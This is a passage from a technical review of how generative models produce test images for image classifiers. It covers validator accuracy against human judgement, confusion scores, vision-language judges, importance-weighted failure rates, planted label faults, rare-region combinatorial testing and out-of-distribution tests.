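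DAIV made both kinds of error on DeepXplore's digits. It rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not, so it was right in 11% of cases. If the unreadable digits were mainly the almost uniform images, a VAE would have reconstructed them easily, which could explain why DAIV accepted them.

### Behind the 78% agreement

Riccio and Tonella conclude that the validators match human judgement well, with an average accuracy of 78%. But people accepted about nine in ten of the images they agreed on, so a validator that accepts everything would also have high accuracy. The table pools the published counts for each collection, so its figures differ slightly from the 78%, which gives every tool equal weight.

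| Images | Valid according to people | Invalid according to people | DAIV correct | SelfOracle correct | Accepting everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 459 | 19 | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | 296 | 70 | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 64 | 6 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| All | 819 | 95 | 70% | 81% | 90% |

Neither validator does better than accepting every image. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Calculated from the same counts, it is 0.09 for DAIV and 0.15 for SelfOracle.

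The results are worse still for latent-space testing. People rejected 26 of the images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, and both validators accepted all 26. The generators and validators learned from the same kind of images, so a validator's VAE can reconstruct most of a generator's mistakes. Nearly all the validators' correct rejections were of DeepJanus's house numbers, and they rejected almost all of those, readable or not.

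A validator of this type also cannot check whether an image still matches its original label, since a five that has become a clear three is still a normal digit. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* left out such validators for this reason and relied on 364 people instead.

### Recognisable but ambiguous images

The longer SINVAD study reaches a more favourable conclusion about the tool. Kang and colleagues wanted to know whether images that confuse a classifier also confuse people. They took 100 handwritten digits and 100 handwritten letters. From each, SINVAD produced an image on the classifier's boundary between the original class and another one. Two standard methods that change pixels, FGSM and C&W, produced images on the same boundary. About 300 people per collection then rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, from 1 to 5.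 The confusion score is

5 − |rating for the other class − rating for the original class|.

A clear seven rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" has a confusion score of 1, and an image with two ratings of 3 has the maximum score of 5. Of the four images from each starting point (the original and one from each method), SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters. People also took longer over SINVAD's digits, averaging 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1 for real ones.

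Kang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that SINVAD's search space matches human perception. A pixel method can change the classifier's prediction while the image still looks like a seven, but SINVAD has to make it look partly like a nine. Meaningless images would also get two equal ratings, so to rule out that possibility, they added the two ratings. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

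That sum shows that the images are not static, but not that they are valid. A clear seven rated 5 and 1 has a sum of 6, and so does an ambiguous shape rated 3 and 3. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the confusion score does not measure validity directly. Their search also looked for the smallest latent change that altered the classifier's answer, which should keep the generated images close to real ones.

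The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that SINVAD's MNIST images look like digits, but often not like the original digit. Kang and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted images on the boundary between classes, but it is a defect for a tester who needs one expected label per image. Their study also does not resolve the doubts about colour photographs, because people rated only handwritten characters.

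### Validators that compare content

Newer validators are designed to check what an image shows. Many need both the original image and the altered one, so they suit a latent search that starts from an encoded photograph but not one that starts from a random draw, which has no original image.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of the difference between the two images. Some compare pixels, and others compare the features that a trained network extracts. One compares segmentations, in which a network assigns each pixel to an object or surface. People first label some pairs of images as valid or invalid, and the program trains a small classifier on the 13 measures for those pairs. The program then accepts the classifier's labels where confidence is high enough, a person labels a random selection of the remaining pairs,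 and the program retrains the classifier. These steps, a form of active learning, repeat until every pair has a label.

Ghobari and colleagues tested it on power-line photographs with artificial rain, fog or snow, and on altered CIFAR-10 images of cars and other things.

| Images | Pairs | Valid | Pairs people had to label for 96% accuracy | For 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 6,493 | 54% | 19.5% | 43% |
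| CIFAR-10 | 1,574 | 81% | 48.8% | 82.1% |

These accuracies include the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct. For CIFAR-10 at 96%, all the errors fall in the 51% that the program classified without human help, so it was right on about 92% of those. That is better than accepting everything, which would score 81%, but people had to label the other 49%. Without active learning, the combined measures were on average 15% more accurate than a threshold on a VAE's reconstruction error, the approach that Ghobari and colleagues attribute to Riccio and Tonella.

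People are also imperfect judges of validity. The two labellers of the power-line images had about three hours of training and written criteria, but their kappa was only 0.69. Ghobari and colleagues dropped the images on which the labellers disagreed. Experts then had to check the rest, because the labellers could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked in the altered image. Online workers may therefore accept images in a specialised task that an expert would reject.

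*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a validator to check whether an altered driving image keeps the original road shape and direction of turn. People judged 108 pairs of images, half accepted by the validator and half rejected. The validator had wrongly accepted 3% of the altered images and wrongly discarded 18% of the valid ones. For testing, wrongly discarding an image is the less serious error because it wastes only computing time. But road shape is much easier to define than the features that make an image recognizable as a pizza.

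### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture, so a tester could use the same model to check validity, by asking whether an image shows a digit, and label preservation, by asking which digit it shows. Neither check requires an original image or a fixed set of measures.

Studies of image generators show that automatic judges can agree closely with people. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), an automatic judge gave the same pass or fail verdict as the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). Agreement depended on how the judge was asked to answer. On 117 questions that required specific evidence from the image, agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when it had to base its answer on that evidence.

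Agreement also depends on the choice of model. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four candidate judges with expert labels for 2,400 outputs and found kappas from 0.47 to 0.81. Even the lowest is far above the values for DAIV and SelfOracle, although the images and questions were different.

According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), leading models can outscore human participants at finding flaws in generated images. This matters more for realism than for validity, because validity by definition depends on what people can recognise.

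These studies did not use images that a search had selected for being misclassified, so agreement may be lower on such images. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the classifier. If both classify an untidy five as a three, the tester will conclude that the label has changed and discard a genuine failure. Including the judge's verdict in the search score would add another risk, because the search could then find images that both networks misclassify.

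Testers can limit the human work by checking a random sample of the failures. *DiffGAN* has experts label a sample, then repeatedly resamples those labels with replacement to estimate the uncertainty in the share of valid tests. If 80 of 100 sampled tests are valid, the share for the whole suite is probably between about 72% and 88%. This gives testers a good estimate of how many failures are valid, but doesn't identify which of the unchecked ones to keep.

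## What does a failure on a generated image show about the classifier?

If a person confirms that a generated image still shows a five and the classifier calls it a three, the classifier is wrong about that image. This single error does not show how often the classifier will make such errors in use, or whether this one is worth fixing. Testers often report a failure rate, the share of generated tests that the classifier gets wrong, but this rate depends heavily on where the latent vectors come from.

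### Failure rate and latent distance

Speth and colleagues measured this dependence with their traffic-sign generator, the conditional VAE with 16 latent coordinates, which they trained on 39,209 photographs of 43 types of German road sign. For each test, the program picks a sign type and draws every coordinate uniformly between −s and s, where s is the sampling range. It can then search for a failure by following the gradient of the classifier's error for 20 steps. The search can move each coordinate by at most the attack strength, which is 0.5 by default.

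Each failure rate below comes from 8,600 tests, 200 per sign. The norms are calculated from the sampling range. A coordinate drawn uniformly between −s and s has variance s²/3, so a vector of 16 such coordinates has a root-mean-square norm of √(16·s²/3), or about 2.31·s.

| Sampling range s | Norm before any search | Failures without search | Failures with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
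| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2% | 68% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 7.9% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 18.1% | 84% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 32.8% | 89% |

Draws from the prior have a root-mean-square norm of 4, and 95% of them have norms between 2.63 and 5.37. At range 1, about nine in ten vectors have norms below this interval. About 98% are within it at range 1.5, and about 94% at range 2, so a check on the norm would accept nearly all the vectors at those two ranges. The failure rate without search quadruples between ranges 1 and 2, even though most vectors move from below the prior's typical norms to within them.

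The rise has two possible causes. Vectors further from the origin produce signs that vary more in brightness, size and blur, and the classifier may be worse at recognising small, dim signs. Speth and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may also generate worse signs from these vectors. They report no human assessment of the tests, so their figures cannot separate the two causes.

At range 0, every test of a given sign starts from the same vector, so the 8,600 tests contain only 43 different images and the percentages are less precise than they look. The 0% means that the classifier recognised all 43 average-looking signs, and the 65% means that the search found failures for 28 of them. The search from the origin can reach a norm of at most 2, so these failures are closer to the centre than almost any draw from the prior. Long latent vectors are evidently not the only source of failures.

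Differences in failure rate between signs are also hard to interpret. With search, 99.85% of the 2,000 tests of the "Bicycles crossing" sign failed, compared with 15.8% for "Stop" and 2.6% for "No entry". Speth and colleagues point out that the last two have a distinctive shape and colour, and that signs with few training photographs tended to fail more often. But the VAE was trained on the same photographs. If only 270 of them showed the bicycle sign, the VAE may generate poor images of it, and the classifier's errors on those images would be counted as failures.

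### One classifier, many failure rates

This classifier misclassified 10.9% of real test photographs. Its failure rate on generated images ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the sampling range and the attack strength. Each figure is a valid estimate of how often the classifier fails on the distribution its test images came from, but only the photographs resemble ordinary use.

The choice of distribution also affects comparisons between classifiers. Speth and colleagues tested a second network, which first straightens and centres the sign, and reported an accuracy of 98.9%.

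| Images | Errors, first network | Errors, second network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 10.9% | 1.1% | 10 |
| Random latent vectors, range 1 | 7.8% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Latent vectors found by search | 75.9% | 44.2% | 1.7 |

The second network is better in every row, but its advantage shrinks from tenfold on photographs to less than twofold under search. A search looks for the worst image near each starting point, so it finds many errors even for a network that classifies nearly all the starting images correctly. Unreadable images would narrow the gap further, because neither network can be expected to classify them correctly.

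### From a sample to errors in use

If a tester knows how probable each latent vector would be in use, importance weighting can correct for the way the program sampled. Let q(z) be the density from which the program drew its n vectors and p(z) the density of the vectors in use. F(z) is 1 if the classifier gets the decoded image wrong and 0 if it does not. The estimated error rate in use is

(1/n) · [F(z₁)·p(z₁)/q(z₁) + … + F(zₙ)·p(zₙ)/q(zₙ)].

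Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, apply this formula to autonomous systems in general. A failure counts for less if the program sampled its region more often than the system would encounter it in actual use.

Suppose 99% of images in use come from an ordinary region of latent space and 1% from a rare one. A tester draws 500 vectors from each region, and the classifier fails on 5 ordinary images and 100 rare ones. The raw failure rate is 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%. Weighting each region's failure rate by its share of images in use gives 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or 1.19%.

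Weighting reduces the number of draws needed when errors are rare. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives the relative error of a plain random sample as √((1 − P)/(N·P)), where P is the error rate and N the number of draws. Estimating a 1% error rate to within about a tenth of its value therefore takes 10,000 draws, and a 0.01% error rate takes a million. According to *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026), the ideal sampling density would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability in use. Nobody can construct this density exactly, because its formula contains the unknown error rate, but it is a guide to choosing one that works well.

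The formula holds only if the program can draw every failing vector that could occur in use. Sampling from a box does not meet this condition, and no weights can recover the failures outside the box. If the prior described use, the box at range 1 would contain only 0.2% of the vectors in use, and the box at range 2 about 47%.

When the weights differ greatly, many tests also add little to the estimate. At range 2, by the usual rule of thumb, 8,600 uniform draws give an estimate about as precise as 300 draws from the prior would, and it covers only the part of the prior inside the box. The vectors found by Speth and colleagues' search cannot be weighted this way because the density q of the points where a search ends is unknown. A tester can still use these vectors to design a new sampling density that concentrates on the regions where failures occurred.

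Choosing p is the hardest part. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls it the operational likelihood model, and it has to come from knowledge of how people will use the system. In the two-region example, the estimate rises from 1.19% to 1.95% if 5% of images in use are rare instead of 1%. Errors in p grow quickly with distance from the origin. Suppose the true standard deviation of each of 16 coordinates is 1.1 and the tester assumes 1. A failure at norm 4 then gets about the right weight, but one at norm 6 gets only a fifth of the weight it should.

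The prior is a convenient choice for p, but it doesn't exactly match the training encodings, nor does it describe the images a camera will record in future use. Image likelihood is not a substitute, because it tends to be higher for plain images. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the classifier errs in each, and weight the cells by an operational profile, a statistical description of future use. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. They demonstrate the method only on simplified cases, and, as with p, the tester has to supply the profile.

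### Images that drop out of the count

Weighting also assumes that F(z) is correct, which requires the expected label to match the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier disagrees with the expected label on 200 of 1,000 generated tests, and people then look at all 1,000.

| What people see | Counted as failures | Counted as passes |
|---|---|---|
| The expected class | 90 | 770 |
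| Another class, which the classifier also named | 40 | 0 |
| Another class, which the classifier did not name | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing recognisable | 60 | 20 |

Only 100 of the 200 apparent failures are real. In 90 of these, the image kept its label, and in the other 10, the label changed but the classifier was still wrong. Another 10 errors are hidden among the passes, because the classifier returned the expected label for an image that no longer shows that class. The corrected failure rate is 110 errors among 920 recognisable images, or 12%, compared with the reported 20%.

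A tester who checks only the failures would miss the hidden errors and would not know the right total to divide by. In the human studies of latent-space tools, the share of failures confirmed by checking was often well below the half assumed here.

### A fault planted on purpose

Speth and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives better evidence about the classifier itself. They deliberately mislabeled training photographs with bright borders, trained new classifiers on them, and checked whether the tests revealed the fault.

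The experiment on the "No passing" sign compared the original classifier with one trained on photographs of which 30% had been mislabelled. On 2,000 images generated from random latent vectors, the original classifier gave the correct sign a probability of nearly 100% almost every time. The faulty one gave it less than 20% on about 500 images. Both classifiers received images from the same distribution, so poor image quality cannot explain this difference. About 1,200 of the faulty classifier's 2,000 test images had bright borders when search was used, compared with about 1,000 under random sampling.

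They then grouped the difficult tests by their latent vectors. For a classifier with 10% of its training images mislabelled, one cluster of 385 tests lay close to the average vector of bright-bordered images, differing by at most 0.41 in any coordinate. The original classifier's three clusters were all at least 1.09 away. The centre of the matching cluster decoded to a sign with bright surroundings, so a person looking at it could have guessed the fault.

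This is a favourable case, because Speth and colleagues chose a fault that shows up on images the VAE can generate. They acknowledge that their method cannot find faults involving features that are missing from the training data or not encoded in the latent space. A low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no faults.

The three clusters of the original classifier are harder to interpret, because they may mark either real weaknesses or regions where the decoder produces poor images of signs. Looking at a cluster's centre may not settle which. The centre is an average of several vectors, which is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, and its image may look more regular than theirs. It is safer to inspect some of the cluster's members too.

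### Searching for rare combinations

A rare image can still be valid. For example, a digit with a very thick stroke and an extreme slant can be readable. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) deliberately look for such rare combinations. They cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky.

Their tool, also called CIT4DNN, adapts combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software testing that tries all combinations of a few settings at a time. It generates tests in four steps:

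1. It divides each latent coordinate into 20 intervals that are equally probable under the prior.
2. It builds a list of rows, each with one interval per coordinate. For any three coordinates, every combination of intervals that is possible in the chosen region appears in at least one row.
3. It picks a latent vector from each row. If the vector's norm is outside the chosen region, a constraint solver finds another vector in the same intervals whose norm is inside it.
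4. It decodes the vectors with a two-stage VAE.

For digits, the VAE has nine useful coordinates, which form 84 groups of three, each with 8,000 combinations. One vector covers one combination in every group, so about 15,000 tests are enough to cover all 672,000 combinations.

The tester sets the regions by probability. The common region contains the middle 99% of norms under the prior, the rare region the next 0.99%, and the very rare region the next 0.0099%. With nine coordinates, a typical norm is 3, and the very rare region consists of norms between about 0.44 and 0.75 and between about 5.95 and 6.81. It therefore includes vectors unusually close to the average as well as vectors unusually far from it.

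Random sampling is a poor way to reach this region. In an hour, it drew 1.5 billion vectors for digits, but only 158,000 fell in the region, and these covered 88% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the combinations in 74 seconds with about 16,000 tests.

Dola and colleagues avoid relying on an expected label by counting a fault when two networks trained for the same task disagree. For TaxiNet and for Udacity, a collection of simulated driving images, the networks return an angle, and a fault is counted only when the two angles have opposite signs and differ by a large enough amount. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The last column is the sum of the two networks' error rates on real test images, which is the highest possible rate of disagreement on those images.

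| Images | Common region | Rare region | Very rare region | Maximum on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 11.3% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 25.6% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 21.9% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 16.3% | 17.0% | – |
| Udacity | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% | – |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become more frequent as inputs become less probable. The counts support this for four collections, most clearly for digits. The researchers suggest that Udacity may be an exception because its test set did not grow from region to region. However, the house-number set did not grow either, and its disagreements still rose by a third.

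It is less certain that these disagreements are faults, because two networks can also disagree about an unreadable image, where neither is wrong in any useful sense. Even in the common region, the networks disagreed at about twice the maximum rate possible on real test images, so the generated images must differ from real ones in some way that affects the classifiers.

Dola and colleagues compared their test images with real images using the FID and two other automatic measures, and found the test images as realistic as random samples from the same VAE. They made this comparison only for the common region. They expect that vectors too far out will decode to images unlike the training data, and leave finding the limit to future work. The increase from 5.2% to 19.6% could therefore reflect weak classifiers, bad digits or both.

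### Realistic images from thinly covered regions

A generator can also target rarity and realism separately. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) measures rarity with the features a trained classifier extracts from an image. For each class, the paper fits a normal distribution to the features of the training images. An image's hardness score is the negative logarithm of its features' density under that distribution, so it is high for a zebra whose features are far from the average zebra's.

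At every denoising step, the program adds two adjustments:

new image = ordinary denoising step + α·(direction of greater rarity) + β·(direction of greater realism).

To steer samples toward greater realism, Sehwag and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish real images from generated ones. When they used only α, the weight on low likelihood, small values gave rarer images but large values ruined them. They explain that poor-quality images also have low likelihood. Raising β, the weight on realism, restored the object and its background. They settled on 0.5 for both weights.

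On ImageNet, their images were rarer than ordinary samples by the hardness score and by two other measures of how few other images lie near a given one. Making 5,000 images in the highest range of hardness took 2.8 days on one graphics processor, compared with 16.8 days when they generated ordinary samples and kept the hard ones. In the lowest of the three ranges, their method saved almost no time.

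Sehwag and colleagues also checked whether the program was copying rare training photographs. The average distance in feature space to the nearest training image was 0.42 for the generated images and 0.29 for real validation images. The larger distance makes copying unlikely, but unrealistic images would also be further from the training set. For some generated images, the nearest real photographs belonged to another class. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to features that are unreliable for rare images, and judge that the generated images still show the right class. A tester would want independent people to confirm the class, because these images were not selected to fool a classifier, and a search for images that do might exploit the same uncertainty.

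Image likelihood would have ranked these pictures in the wrong order. DenseFlow, a flow model, gave the rare images a negative log-likelihood of 2.8, real ImageNet photographs 3.4 and sketches 1.2. Lower values mean more probable, so it rated the real photographs least probable. *Devil is in the Details* notes that later work made exact likelihoods available for diffusion models too, but DenseFlow's values were already exact, so greater accuracy is unlikely to solve the problem.

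### How strict should the constraints be?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, propose looking for errors that are relatively likely to occur in operation. They argue that testing without considering how a model will be used is likely to waste resources on failures that are unrealistic or almost never occur.

Speth and colleagues' program generated 86,000 tests in seven minutes, and about 65,000 of them failed. A person who spent two seconds on each failed image would need 36 hours to look at them all. *CIT4DNN* concentrates on rare inputs, but *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that such inputs may not expose a model's weaknesses.

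The opposite view is that strict constraints remove the images on which classifiers are weakest. Speth and colleagues' classifier got 10.9% of real photographs wrong but failed on only 2.2% of signs generated with a sampling range of 0.5. Testing only with samples that close to the centre would have underestimated the error rate on real photographs by a factor of about five. Heavy truncation carries a similar risk, since it also favours average-looking images.

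Part of this disagreement comes from using a limit on latent distance to exclude both rare images and bad ones. If testers can check realism separately, as Sehwag and colleagues try to do, they have less reason to exclude rare images because of their latent vectors. Whether an image is a fair test depends on whether people can read it, regardless of how far its latent vector is from the middle of the prior.

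If images in use followed the prior, about one digit image in 10,000 would fall in the very rare region, and disagreements there would affect about 0.002% of all images. Disagreements in the common region would affect about 5.2%. A failure in the very rare region would have to be about 2,700 times as harmful as one in the common region for the two regions to matter equally. That is implausible for sorting post, but quite possible for a car that does not detect a lorry. The prior may also understate how often images from the very rare region occur, because images that are rare in the training data can be common in other settings.

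A tester can postpone the decision by reporting results for each region separately. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) does this for artificially corrupted digits. It finds directions in latent space along which the classifier performs worse, and estimates accuracy based on where an image lies in that space. Readers can then weight the regions to suit their own use.

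### Retraining on the failures

If the failures reveal real gaps in what a classifier has learned, training on them should help. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, an earlier paper by the developers of LATTE, reports that retraining on its generated failures can improve classification accuracy. Showing that the failures themselves caused the improvement would also require retraining on the same number of ordinary generated images and comparing accuracy on real images. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Dream the Impossible* that generated images of the task's own classes improved a classifier even though nobody had selected them as failures.

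Wrong labels can reverse the benefit. Speth and colleagues' planted faults show how much damage they can do:

| Training images that matched the planted fault | Accuracy on real test photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| 2% | 87.8% |
| 5% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% |
| 20% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 59.1% |

Label errors from a latent search may be less systematic than these, which all concern bright borders, and so may do less harm. But they are not random, because the search selects for images that have moved towards a particular rival class. If a five has become a readable three and the tester adds it to the training set as a five, the classifier learns to label threes as fives, which is the kind of mistake the test was supposed to expose.

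### When an out-of-distribution image is the right test

Some systems include an out-of-distribution detector, which should reject images that do not belong to any of the classifier's classes. They need one because standard training only minimises errors on familiar data and leaves the classifier overconfident about everything else (Du, 2025, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*). An image from outside the classes is a valid test of the detector, which passes if it rejects the image.

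Du and colleagues generate such images deliberately, to train a detector. Their method, Dream-OOD, first trains a network to place each image near the text embedding of its class name, in the space that Stable Diffusion uses for prompts. It then finds training images at the edge of a class, which are those far from their nearest neighbours. It adds random noise to their embeddings several times and keeps the result furthest from the training data. The method rescales this embedding to the length of the original one, so it is unusual in direction but not in length. Stable Diffusion then turns it into a picture.

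A classifier trained with these pictures learned to separate them from images of its 100 ImageNet classes. Du and colleagues then tested it on four collections of real images from outside those classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of images from the familiar classes. It wrongly accepted 38.8% of the outside images on average, compared with 44.0% for NPOS, which trains on unusual embeddings without turning them into pictures, and 41.2% for ReAct, the best method that did not generate outliers. On photographs of textures, however, the Dream-OOD classifier wrongly accepted 54.0%, while the NPOS classifier accepted only 9.0%. Dream-OOD's accuracy on the familiar classes was 87.5%, compared with 87.6% for standard training.

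These results concern training, but the same images could serve as tests. Pasquini and colleagues' shoe images would be especially hard tests for a detector that checks latent vectors, because they came from vectors that passed a statistical test. The tester still has to look at the images, since an unusual latent vector does not guarantee an out-of-distribution image. Leśniak and colleagues' generator produced faces from latent regions where it had no training, and a detector would be right to accept such a face. Rare but readable images are also useful tests, which the detector fails if it rejects them.
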